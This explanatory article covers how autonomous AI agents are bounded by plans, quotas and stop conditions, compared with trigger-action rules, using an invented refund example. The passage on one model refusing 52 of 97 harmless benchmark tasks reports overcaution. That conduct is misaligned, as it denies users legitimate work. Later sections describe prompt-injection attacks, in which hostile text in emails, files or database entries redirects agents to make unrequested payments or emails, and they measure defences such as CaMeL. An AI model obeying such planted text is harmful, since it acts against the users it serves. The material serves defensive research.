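# Explicit, reviewable plans with stop conditions for autonomous software agents

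## What an agent's plan, quotas and stop conditions are

An autonomous software agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) repeatedly selects an action and uses the result to select the next one. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and research markets. The agents' actions can cost money or change records. Because no programmer fixes the order of these actions in advance, reading an agent's code is not enough to know what it will do. A written plan can provide that information, together with quotas that limit what the agent may use and stop conditions that end its work.

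### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so to act on anything it needs a second program around it, called a harness. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on giving agents reusable skills, places the harness between the model and the computer it works on, where the harness connects to the model, offers it a set of tools, runs the tools it calls and controls how much of the history it receives. A tool is any operation the model can call, such as "read a file" or "issue a refund".

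Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools, the user's task and the history so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and the inputs to give it.
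3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it.
4. The harness adds the result to the history.
5. The longer history goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until something ends it.

*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives a small example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass, the model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the faulty file and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they all pass. On the fourth, it replies that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool call. Nobody gave the model these steps in advance. Larger jobs run much longer, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

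In that example the model in effect decided when it had finished. Many harnesses add other exits. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can stop in four ways. The model can call a special completion tool or reply without a tool call, and the harness can end the run after three failed attempts in a row to recover from an error or when the number of passes reaches a set limit. Developers sometimes have to set such a limit themselves. In the September 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, the default for both turns and dollars spent is "No limit", although Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that a loop with no effective limit can go on triggering model calls and tool calls indefinitely.

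### Why the code does not show the sequence of actions

The code of the loop is short. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies the same design to robots, fits the whole control flow into a few lines, with no special logic for any particular tool. Moving, gripping and talking to the user are all entries in one list. On each pass, the model picks a tool, the harness runs it and the result is added to the history. A programmer can't tell from the code which tools will run, in what order or how many times, because the model chooses them during the run.

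Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths written by a programmer, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. An agent's list of tools shows the limits of what it can do through its harness, since an agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund that way. But a reader can't tell from the list how many refunds an agent with the tool will issue, or to whom.

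Watching one run does not fully show what an agent will do on the next. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times. On identical inputs, the most consistent model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) produced 2.3 different sequences of actions on average, and the least consistent (Llama 3.1 70B) produced 4.2. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

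*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a seemingly more reassuring result. Over repeated identical runs, agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with a mean consistency score of 0.87. The two findings are compatible because a count of distinct sequences treats one changed step as a new sequence, while two runs that differ in one step can still score high on similarity. The inputs that agents gave to the tools were less consistent, scoring only 0.69. This is more worrying for anyone who lets an agent handle money, because the agent may call the refund tool at the expected moment in every run and still enter a different amount. Vague task descriptions lowered the input score by 28 percent relative to structured ones, a larger effect than the choice of model had. This is some evidence that a precise written task makes a run easier to predict.

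### A refund run

Suppose that a company's billing system has charged 180 customers twice. No charge exceeds $60, and the refunds should total about $5,400, or $30 per customer on average. The company gives the job to an agent that can read billing records, issue refunds and send email. (The case is invented, but Anthropic lists refunds among the actions that customer-support agents can take.) To save time the agent runs four workers in parallel, each with a loop of its own. The company sets five limits, which apply to the four workers together:

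| What the limit covers | Ceiling | What the job should need |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunded | $6,000 | about $5,400 |
| Any single refund | $60 | $60 or less |
| Number of refunds | 200 | 180 |
| Model calls | 400 | 360, if each customer takes two |
| Time | 2 hours | not known before a test |

Most of the limits are slightly above the expected figures, so an ordinary run should finish without reaching them. Each limit can also prevent overruns that the others would allow. For example, without the limit on the total refunded, the limits on the number and size of refunds would still let the agent issue 200 refunds of $60. That would come to $12,000, more than twice what the company owes.

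### Plan, quota, stop condition, declaration

A plan is a description of the steps an agent intends to take and what each will affect, written before the agent acts. The plan for the refund run might be to find the duplicate charge on each of the 180 listed accounts, refund it once, and send each customer one email. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan" mode in which, according to Anthropic, the model explores and proposes changes without editing the user's source files.

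Engineers also use the word "plan" more loosely. Codex gives its model a tool for updating a task plan during a run. The agents in *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, have a "plan" action that overwrites the previous plan each time they use it. Such plans are working notes that may well help the model, but a person's approval of the first version doesn't carry over to the second.

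A quota is a limit on what a run may use or do. *IdeaTaste* sets a simple one, allowing each run at most 20 model calls. Every step uses one call, whether the agent is searching or rewriting its draft.

A stop condition is a stated test that ends a run as soon as it is met, whether or not the task has succeeded. Under the two-hour limit, for example, the run ends when the time is up, even if 30 customers are still waiting. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a proposal for putting formal bounds on agents, lists four common kinds: a budget runs out, a time limit expires, someone cancels the run from outside, or the agent hits an error it cannot recover from.

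Quotas and stop conditions overlap, since reaching a quota often ends the run. But if a worker tries to refund $75, which is over the $60 limit, the harness can refuse that payment and let the run continue. The exact wording of a limit also matters. In Ye and Tan's formulas, an agent respects a budget *b* as long as its consumption *c* satisfies *c* ≤ *b*, but the contract is violated once *c* ≥ *b*. A run that has used exactly its budget therefore respects the budget and violates the contract at the same time. In the refund run, the 200th refund is within the limit, and the harness should refuse the 201st.

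The declaration is the written record of the plan, the quotas and the stop conditions, made before the agent runs. In Ye and Tan's scheme, a contract begins in a "drafted" state, in which it has all its terms but no work has started, and then becomes active. It has seven parts: inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. The contract covers quotas and stop conditions thoroughly but includes little of the plan, since none of the parts lists the steps the agent will take. The list of skills comes closest because it rules out some actions. For example, an agent with a contract for data analysis may not use payment tools, even if it could technically reach them.

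### Soft and hard enforcement

Soft enforcement means telling the model its limits and relying on it to stay within them, so the limits may not hold. The feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* works this way. A developer gives the model a budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model sees a running countdown as it works so that it can pace itself and finish tidily. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and says the model may overrun it when breaking off an action would do more harm than completing it.

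Limits that exist only as text can also be lost during long runs. A model can read only so much text at once, so when the history nears that size, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. If the $6,000 limit were stated only in the agent's first message, the summary could omit it when the agent was halfway through the list of customers.

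Under hard enforcement, a program outside the model blocks or halts any action that breaches the limit. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this on Anthropic's platform. He asked an agent for a brief on a software market and capped the session at ten cents. The platform paused the agent after eleven tool calls, before it had written any of the brief. The session had by then cost twelve cents, because the platform checks the total between requests to the model and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. When he raised the cap to $5.00, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at a total cost of $1.83.

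That cap would do little for the refund company's main worry, because it covers only the cost of running the model. An agent could refund far more than $6,000 while using little of its session budget. A hard limit on refunds needs a separate counter, in the refund tool or in the harness, that all four workers must share.

Harnesses can enforce permissions just as strictly. According to Anthropic, instructions in the prompt shape what the model in Claude Code tries to do, while the program decides what to allow. A user can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the program ask first. An "ask" rule creates an approval gate, a point at which a run pauses until a person accepts, edits or rejects the proposed action. Claude Code shows the exact command, and the user can approve it once or, for many commands, approve similar ones from then on. If the user refuses and adds a comment,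 the model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. If the user refuses without a comment, the main agent stops.

A gate in the refund run could require approval once, before the first payment, with the list of 180 accounts and amounts on the screen, or before every payment, which would mean 180 interruptions. Course slides from UT Austin on agent permissions treat what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval as separate settings, and attribute "prompt fatigue" to the approval setting. Limits on access should hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A gate can't guarantee that, because it depends on the person who answers.

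### Three questions to answer before a run

A declaration should specify what the agent will do, the most it may use or change, and what ends the run. The refund agent's plan is to send one refund and one email to each of 180 named accounts. Its five limits cap what it may use or change. The run ends when every account has received its refund and email, when the total, the number of refunds, the model calls or the time reaches its ceiling, or when someone at the company cancels it.

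A reader who has only some of these answers can miss expensive mistakes. The plan limits each customer to one refund, but if the agent misread the records and paid everybody $60, it would hand out $10,800 without paying anyone outside the list. The $6,000 quota would halt it after 100 customers. But after correctly refunding all 180 customers a total of $5,400, the agent would still have $600 and 20 refunds left, so no quota would stop it from paying $30 to a 181st customer, whom the company never overcharged. That mistake can be caught only if a person or a program compares the payment with the plan's list of accounts.

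## How single-trigger automation compares

A lot of automation involves no agent. In a single-trigger rule, one event sets off one fixed action, as when a shop's system emails a receipt after each sale. Because the action is fixed in advance, a reader can learn more about what will happen from the rule than from an agent's code. But most rules don't limit the total number of actions, so a rule can work exactly as written and still cost a company a lot of money.

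### The event-condition-action rule

Database researchers gave these rules their standard form, the event-condition-action (ECA) rule. An "active" database uses ECA rules to react to changes in its own data. An event starts the rule, the database tests a condition, and if the condition is true, it carries out an action.

Consumer services later adopted the idea. IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", launched in 2011 and lets people who can't program connect online services and household devices. For example, a user can have it copy every photo they like on one service to a folder on another. Researchers call this trigger-action programming.

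*AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019), a paper on generating and repairing rules automatically, describes two common forms of rule. The simpler is "IF event THEN action". The other adds a condition, as in "IF event WHILE state THEN action". An event happens at one moment ("it begins to rain"), while a state lasts for some time ("it is raining").

The refund job from the previous section could be a rule of the longer kind: "IF the billing system marks a charge as a duplicate, WHILE the charge is $60 or less and has had no refund, THEN refund it." A reader can tell from that one line what starts the rule, what it tests and the only thing it can do. It can't email anybody, choose a different amount or refund a charge without the mark. It also handles identical cases the same way, which an agent may not do.

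### What a rule leaves out

Suppose that a fault in the billing system marks 10,000 ordinary charges of $30 as duplicates. The rule fires 10,000 times. Each charge has the mark, is under $60 and has had no refund, so every firing is correct, and $300,000 leaves the company. Nothing limits the total because the condition applies to one charge at a time. An agent acting on the same false marks, under the limits in the previous section, would have to stop after 200 refunds and $6,000. (The trading firm Knight Capital had a comparable failure in 2012, with stock orders in place of refunds.)

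A rule also doesn't specify the result its author wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who wants the window closed whenever it is raining and writes "IF it begins to rain THEN close the window". If somebody opens the window ten minutes into the storm, the rule does nothing, because the rain has already begun. The person needs another rule for that case, and nothing in the first rule shows that it is missing.

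The refund rule has a similar gap. The company wants each customer to end up with one charge. If the billing system marks each charge in a pair as a duplicate of the other, both pass the test, and the rule refunds both. All 180 customers then get their purchase free, and the company refunds $10,800 instead of the $5,400 it owed.

### When one rule sets off another

In an active database, one rule can trigger another because a rule's action changes the data, and each change is an event. This is often useful, but it can create loops. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes the basic case, in which two rules trigger each other. Longer loops can run through several rules.

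A billing department could build such a loop out of three sensible rules:

1. When the system marks a charge as a duplicate, refund it.
2. When a refund reopens an invoice, charge the customer's card for the amount due.
3. When a card has two charges for the same invoice, mark the later one as a duplicate.

A refund under rule 1 reopens the invoice, so rule 2 charges the card again. Rule 3 marks the new charge as a duplicate, and rule 1 refunds it. The test for earlier refunds doesn't help, because each round creates a new charge that hasn't been refunded. A ceiling on the company's net loss wouldn't help much either, since every new charge cancels the refund before it. A ceiling on the number of refunds would end the loop. Nobody is likely to notice the problem by reading any one of the rules, especially if three different teams wrote them.

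### How AWS Lambda stops loops

Some platforms look for loops while the automation is running. Amazon Web Services (AWS) Lambda runs a customer's code each time a chosen event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. In AWS's example, a misconfigured function sends a processed message back to the queue it came from, where it starts the function again. Lambda has stopped such loops since July 2023, when AWS (2023) introduced loop detection for two of its messaging services, SQS and SNS.

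AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the current documentation, explains that each event carries a hidden count of how many times it has already started the function. The count rises whenever the function passes the event on to a supported service. AWS calls the runs that descend from one original event a "chain of requests". After about 16 runs in a chain, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the customer. If the message came from an SQS queue, the queue may retry it several times, and Lambda blocks each retry. The queue can then move the message to a "dead-letter queue", which holds failed messages for inspection.

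This is a stop condition with hard enforcement, and AWS turns it on by default, so customers don't have to think of it. It now also covers loops that pass through AWS's file storage or one of its event-routing services, and loops made up only of Lambda functions. In August 2026, AWS (2026) announced it for all commercial regions. But Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database, or one whose function uses an outdated version of AWS's software kit. Customers can also switch the protection off for functions that loop on purpose. The warning email may arrive up to three and a half hours after the stop, though a usage metric records the stop immediately.

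For the refund company, the main weakness is that Lambda counts runs within each chain separately. The 10,000 false marks would start 10,000 chains of one run each, so none would come near the limit of about 16. If the refund function also wrote its messages back to its own queue and didn't test for earlier refunds, each chain would run about 16 times before Lambda stopped it, allowing roughly 160,000 refunds, or $4.8 million. AWS recommends alarms for unusual volumes, based on the number of runs and the customer's AWS bill. An alarm on the number of runs might catch this fault, but the refunds would continue until somebody responded.

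### How people misread rules

The main advantage of a rule is that people can read it before it runs, so it matters whether they read it correctly. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) tested this in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*. They identified ten classes of bug, involving control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. They then showed 153 people finished rules, half of which contained one of these bugs, and asked what the rules would do. For most classes, the bug made a rule's behavior harder to predict. This is a problem for review, because faulty rules are the ones a reviewer most needs to understand.

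Repairing rules is even harder. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave 30 people five sets of almost-correct rules in a simulated house, where they could watch the devices misbehave and then edit the rules. Of the ten participants who worked without special tools, at most two fully fixed the problem on each of four tasks. Five fixed it on the easiest task, which needed only a change to a time setting.

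In 21 of the 50 sessions without tools, the participant misunderstood what IF, WHILE or THEN meant, and all 21 sessions failed. Several people thought that "IF brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room was dark, when it applies only at the moment the reading drops below 3. Some added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to run at 10pm as well. This almost entirely disabled the rule, because it could then run only if its event occurred at exactly 10pm. In seven sessions, people imagined links between rules, such as a later rule waiting for an earlier one to finish.

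The confusion between events and states is an old problem. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak argued that earlier work had neglected the distinction. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro were still looking for wording to make the distinction clear to non-programmers.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a company's billing staff, since the participants were dealing with household devices and many had little or no programming experience. But experience seems to help only somewhat. In the 2022 study, it correlated weakly with success (0.275, just short of statistical significance), and six experienced participants gave up on one task because they were determined to use a loop, which the rule language doesn't have. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet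 of Things* (2015) also reports that even experienced programmers find sets of independent rules hard to write and reason about.

### Checking rules by program

Since people misread rules, several research groups have built programs to check them. AutoTap, the tool from the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a statement of what should always or never be true. To find out what people want to state, the researchers asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten such statements each, and nearly all of the answers fitted seven templates. One template is "[state] should always be active while [state]". The tool translates the user's choices into a logical formula, which for the window is

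G(raining → window closed)

where G means "at all times" and the arrow means "implies".

AutoTap then models every situation the devices can be in. Rain and a window give four combinations, and the formula forbids the one where it is raining and the window is open. The tool looks for every change that leads from a permitted combination to the forbidden one. There are two, since the rain can begin while the window is open, or the window can open while it is raining. For each change, AutoTap adds a rule that responds with an action the devices can perform. Both rules close the window, because software can't stop the rain.

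The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of devices. The simulated house in the 2022 study had 162 devices, and if each could only be on or off, there would be 2¹⁶² combinations, a 49-digit number. AutoTap keeps its models manageable by including only the devices named in the formula and those that can affect them through other rules.

To see whether people do better with such statements than with rules, the researchers gave 78 people seven tasks each from a set of 14. Some wrote ordinary rules and the others filled in AutoTap's templates. Template users succeeded more often on each of the 14 tasks, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The gap was widest on tasks that needed more than one rule. In one task, participants had to keep a robot vacuum cleaner from running while the curtains were open, because it got stuck on the drawstring. Fewer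 than 5 percent of the rule writers covered both the vacuum starting while the curtains are open and somebody opening the curtains while the vacuum is running. Over 55 percent of the template users solved the task with a single statement. The comparison probably favors the templates because, as the researchers acknowledge, they based the tasks on the kinds of statements the templates were designed for.

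AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct statements that participants wrote. When the researchers damaged correct rules in 25 ways, AutoTap repaired 23. Both failures involved a rule that triggers itself. The temperature was supposed to stay at or below 80°F, but the damaged rule responded to any reading above 80 by setting the thermostat to 81, which triggered the rule again. AutoTap ignores violations that last only until the next rule fires, and here the next rule was always about to fire, so it found nothing to repair.

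That tolerance for brief violations makes sense for a window, which can be open in the rain for a second without much harm, but it suits payments less well because the company may not get the money back. A refund limit has to block the payment before it goes out. None of the seven templates limits a count or a sum, so even a fully checked set of rules could let the $300,000 go out, unless someone gave the tool a running total as one of its states.

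*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) presents a tool that flags possible problems in a set of rules and simulates the rules step by step, so users can check them before relying on them. In a trial with 15 users, the tool helped them find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

All of these tools still depend on people to say what they want or to judge the warnings. In a survey of 447 people about such tools, over 90 percent wrote a suitable statement for some scenarios, and nobody did for others. Participants also didn't always mind the patterns that the tools flagged as problems.

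### Rules and agents side by side

The table compares a lone rule, a set of rules that can trigger one another, and an agent with and without a declaration.

| | What a reader can learn beforehand | Possible outcomes | What bounds the total | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone rule** | The event, the test and the one action | Two per event: it acts or it doesn't | Only the number of events, unless the rule has a quota | Trigger the event with the condition true, then false |
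| **Many interacting rules** | Each rule, but not easily the chains between them | Many, depending on the states and the order of events | The number of events and the length of the chains, which a platform may limit | Check or simulate the whole set |
| **Agent without a declaration** | The task, the tools and any permissions | Too many to list, since the model chooses actions and inputs | Whatever limits the harness or the tools happen to have | Run it repeatedly and watch, knowing that the next run may differ |
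| **Agent with a declaration** | The intended steps, the quotas and the stop conditions | Still many, but within the limits if enforcement is hard | The quotas, if a program outside the model enforces them | Try to breach each limit, and compare runs with the plan |

A single rule is the easiest of the four to read and test, and it is the better choice when a simple check can identify the right cases and every case needs the same response. The refund job may well meet both conditions. If the billing system can recognize a duplicate from the invoice number, a rule will refund the exact amount every time, with no model calls to pay for. An agent is more useful when the cases need judgment. For example, a customer with two identical charges may have placed two identical orders, and the only evidence could be in an email exchange.

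If the company chooses the rule, it can still apply the agent's quota by requiring that total refunds, including the new one, stay within $6,000. With 10,000 charges falsely marked, the rule would then pay 200 customers and leave the other 9,800 charges for a person to examine. The platform would have to keep a running total across every firing of the rule, which a basic rule service may not offer.

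The company would also have to decide when the total resets. An agent's run ends, but a rule stays on for months, so a permanent ceiling of $6,000 would eventually block legitimate refunds. If the total resets every day, a fault that lasts a week could cost $42,000. If the rule instead stays off after reaching its ceiling until a person has investigated the cause, the loss stops at $6,000.

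## How a plan is written so that it can be checked

If a company has an agent issue refunds, someone has to be able to compare the agent's payments with its plan. How well that works depends on the plan's form, which is usually prose, a list of steps with set fields, a graph of states, or program code. Prose is the easiest for people to read, but programs can check the other three much more thoroughly.

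*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check agents' plans. It pairs each action in a plan with the state of things just before it. Prose plans usually include the actions but leave out the states.

### The refund plan in prose

An agent might propose this plan for the refund run:

> I will find the customers with double charges, refund them, and email each one an apology.

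A busy manager would probably approve the plan, but it doesn't specify which customers to refund, whether to refund one charge or both, or what to do if a payment fails. An agent that refunded both charges on every account could fairly claim to have followed it. A program can check almost nothing, because the plan doesn't list accounts or amounts to compare with the payments.

### The refund plan with fields

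The second version has three steps, each with the same six fields. The precondition is what must be true just before the step, and the expected effect is what should be different afterwards. The last field lists anything the model may still decide during the run.

| Field | Step 1: read | Step 2: refund | Step 3: email |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Billing lookup | Refund tool | Email tool |
| **Target** | The 180 listed accounts, in four batches of 45, one per worker | The later of the two charges on each account | The address on the account |
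| **Precondition** | None | Both charges have the same invoice number and amount, and neither has had a refund | The refund has gone through |
| **Expected effect** | No change | The customer gets back the exact amount of the later charge, $60 or less, once | The customer has one email stating that amount |
| **Can it be undone?** | Nothing to undo | Not reliably, since the company would have to charge the card again | No |
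| **Choices left open** | None | None. If the precondition fails, the worker sets the account aside for a person | The wording of the apology |

Writing the plan this way exposes several errors that the prose hides:

- **Refunding both charges.** After the first refund, the precondition for a second one is false.
- **Paying twice after a timeout.** The refund tool may fail to reply even though the money has gone out, and the worker may try again. The precondition prevents this only if the tool tests it against current records at the moment of payment. The batch that the worker read at the start could be an hour old.
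- **Two workers paying the same customer.** The target field gives each worker its own 45 accounts. The prose plan has no place for this.
- **Announcing a refund that failed.** The email has to wait until the refund has gone through.
- **Running out of model calls.** The plan needs 4 calls to read the batches, 360 to refund and email, and 4 for the workers' closing replies. That makes 368, under the ceiling of 400. If the workers looked up each account separately, the job would need more than 540 calls, and the run would stop with about 47 customers still waiting.

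A program can check that the plan uses only permitted tools, that the 180 accounts are all different, and that every step that can't be undone has a precondition. It can't check whether these are the right 180 customers, so if the billing system produced a faulty list, the plan could still pass every check.

Preconditions and effects come from an older branch of AI research, which has written them in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), since the 1990s. A language model can translate a prose request into PDDL for a program to check, but according to Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of such translations on one benchmark kept the original meaning. Faulty translations are often valid PDDL, so a checker could approve a plan for a different job. The evidence is weak, since the survey gives seven of its nine main claims its lowest certainty rating,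 and PDDL is harder to write than a table with six fields. Still, a person should compare the fields with the original request before trusting any automatic check of them.

### Graphs and code

A list works well for a plan whose steps always come in the same order, but a graph is clearer when there are branches and loops. Each node is a possible state of an account, such as "listed", "refunded", "emailed" or "set aside", and each arrow is an action that moves the account to another state. A reader can see that no arrow leads from "refunded" back to "listed", so no account gets a second refund. A program can follow every path, even in a graph too large for anyone to read. But a graph of one account doesn't show amounts, or the total that four workers are spending at the same time.

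The plan can also be a program that the harness runs directly:

```
for account in approved_accounts:
    earlier, later = read_charges(account)
    if (earlier.invoice == later.invoice
            and earlier.amount == later.amount
            and not earlier.refunded
            and not later.refunded):
        refund(later, later.amount)
        send_email(account, "refund notice", later.amount)
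```

This is the most exact of the four forms, and the company can try it on invented records first. But only people who can read code can review it, and it leaves out anything not needed to run it, such as a note that refunds are hard to undo. The loop also mistakenly skips any account that fails the test without reporting it, although the table required the worker to set such accounts aside for a person.

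Longer programs are much harder to review. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, measured plans that language models had written as code. For AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the average plan had 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, their best method produced plans with 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of the steps in those plans were fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion, but a reviewer would still have to read them. Two plans for the same task had little in common, so approving one is little evidence that the next is acceptable.

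### Fixing the plan or revising it

A plan written before the run can't respond to a surprise unless it already has a branch for that case. Suppose a worker finds an account with charges of $30 and $35. An agent that can revise its plan might read the customer's emails and work out that these were separate orders, but it might also send a $5 credit that nobody approved. Under the fixed plan, the worker sets the account aside, which is safer but takes up an employee's time.

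How much an agent loses by fixing its plan in advance depends on the task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a database agent that normally looks at the results of a query and decides whether they answer the question. With a fixed plan, it can no longer do this. An email assistant loses much less. If a user asks it to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, the plan can still specify that it will look up the frequent contacts and then send each of them the message, leaving only the recipients to be filled in later.

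Revising a plan can also use many more tokens. Foerster and colleagues compared a single plan written at the start with Fides, a system that calls the planning model again at every step. The single plan used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent with no plan of this kind, and Fides used 29.6 times as many. On the first attempt, the single plan solved 41.7 percent of 60 tasks and Fides solved 33.3 percent. With five attempts per task, the two were about equal. The comparison may understate the value of revision, because Fides hides the results of tool calls from its planner for security reasons. An ordinary agent sees those results and has more information to use when it revises.

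### Why a fixed plan resists hostile text

The security argument for fixing the plan is that it helps guard against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An ordinary agent reads this text in the same history as the user's instructions, so a note on a customer's account could lead the refund agent to pay someone who isn't on the list.

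In the defence that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call "plan-then-execute", the model reads only the user's request before it commits to a list of tool calls. The harness then runs only those calls. Their results can fill gaps in the plan but can't add a step. In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has one call to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can change the email's contents, but it can't change the recipient or cause a second email.

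The remaining risk depends on how much of each step the plan specifies. If a file assistant commits only to "find" and "move", hostile text could still make it move private files to a public folder. A refund plan that named its tools but left the accounts and amounts blank would have the same weakness. The plan in the table specifies both and leaves open only the wording of the apology, which a standard email would settle too.

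### How CaMeL works

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these designs from case studies and don't measure what they cost. Most of the measurements concern CaMeL, a stricter system that Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code line by line. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

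1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a Python program.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the results of tool calls in variables. The planning model never reads them.
3. When the program has to make sense of outside text, such as finding an order number in an email, it passes the text to a second model. That model has no tools and can only return a value.
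4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call, it checks the inputs against security policies.

The first three steps protect the choice of actions, and the policies protect the data. For example, the refund company could block any refund whose amount came from a customer's message instead of the billing records.

### What CaMeL costs

Both early measurements come from papers that proposed other defences. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 of those tasks and let 4 of the attacks through.

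Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. The table shows results without CaMeL and with it applied to every agent.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
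| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

The figures for Fable 5 are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its figure fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's useful work by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because no attack had succeeded without it. This result may understate CaMeL's value for strong models. The researchers warn that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's limit on new actions doesn't depend on the planning model recognizing an attack, so it should hold up better as attackers improve.

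How many points strong models lose also varies with the task. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points, while Fable 5 lost 21. Most failures on the two benchmarks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some, an agent requested records from one period, received records from a nearby period, and continued as if they were correct. A precondition requiring the dates to match could have caught this error.

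All of these runs had CaMeL's data policies switched off. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, switched them on for AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to the refund job. CaMeL then blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the policies. For a refund company, the policies protect payment details but also block a lot of legitimate work.

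### Replies and improvements

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. If a program changes a variable on only one branch, the variable's value can reveal a secret even when that branch doesn't run, and CaMeL may still treat the value as public. Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents that comes with machine-checked proofs of how it handles such data. It lets a plan mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. Like the "choices left open" field, the mark lets a reviewer find the exact line where the plan relies on someone else's text.

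An agent built in LLMbda completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies enabled, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't help much in this case, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.

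In the same experiments, a fixed plan alone is enough protection in 97 of the benchmark's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, because a normal plan for the task contains no tool call that the attack could use. The other 47 also need some control over the data. But a fixed plan can still place almost no limit on the agent. When a user told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose any action.

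Another weakness appears when agents pass work to each other. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent pasted text from a database into its request to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request, including a hostile line from the database, as trusted instructions and added an email the user hadn't asked for. This happened even though each agent was running CaMeL correctly. The researchers' improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and blocks any request that mixes them. It stopped every attack in their tests, but GPT-5.5's success on ordinary tasks fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent. If a coordinator hands accounts to the four refund workers, it should likewise pass customers' notes only as data.

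Screen-operating agents are a harder case because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. On the first attempt, it solved 28 percent of the tasks that the undefended model had solved. A company can't issue a refund five times and keep the best result, so the first-attempt figure is more relevant for payments.

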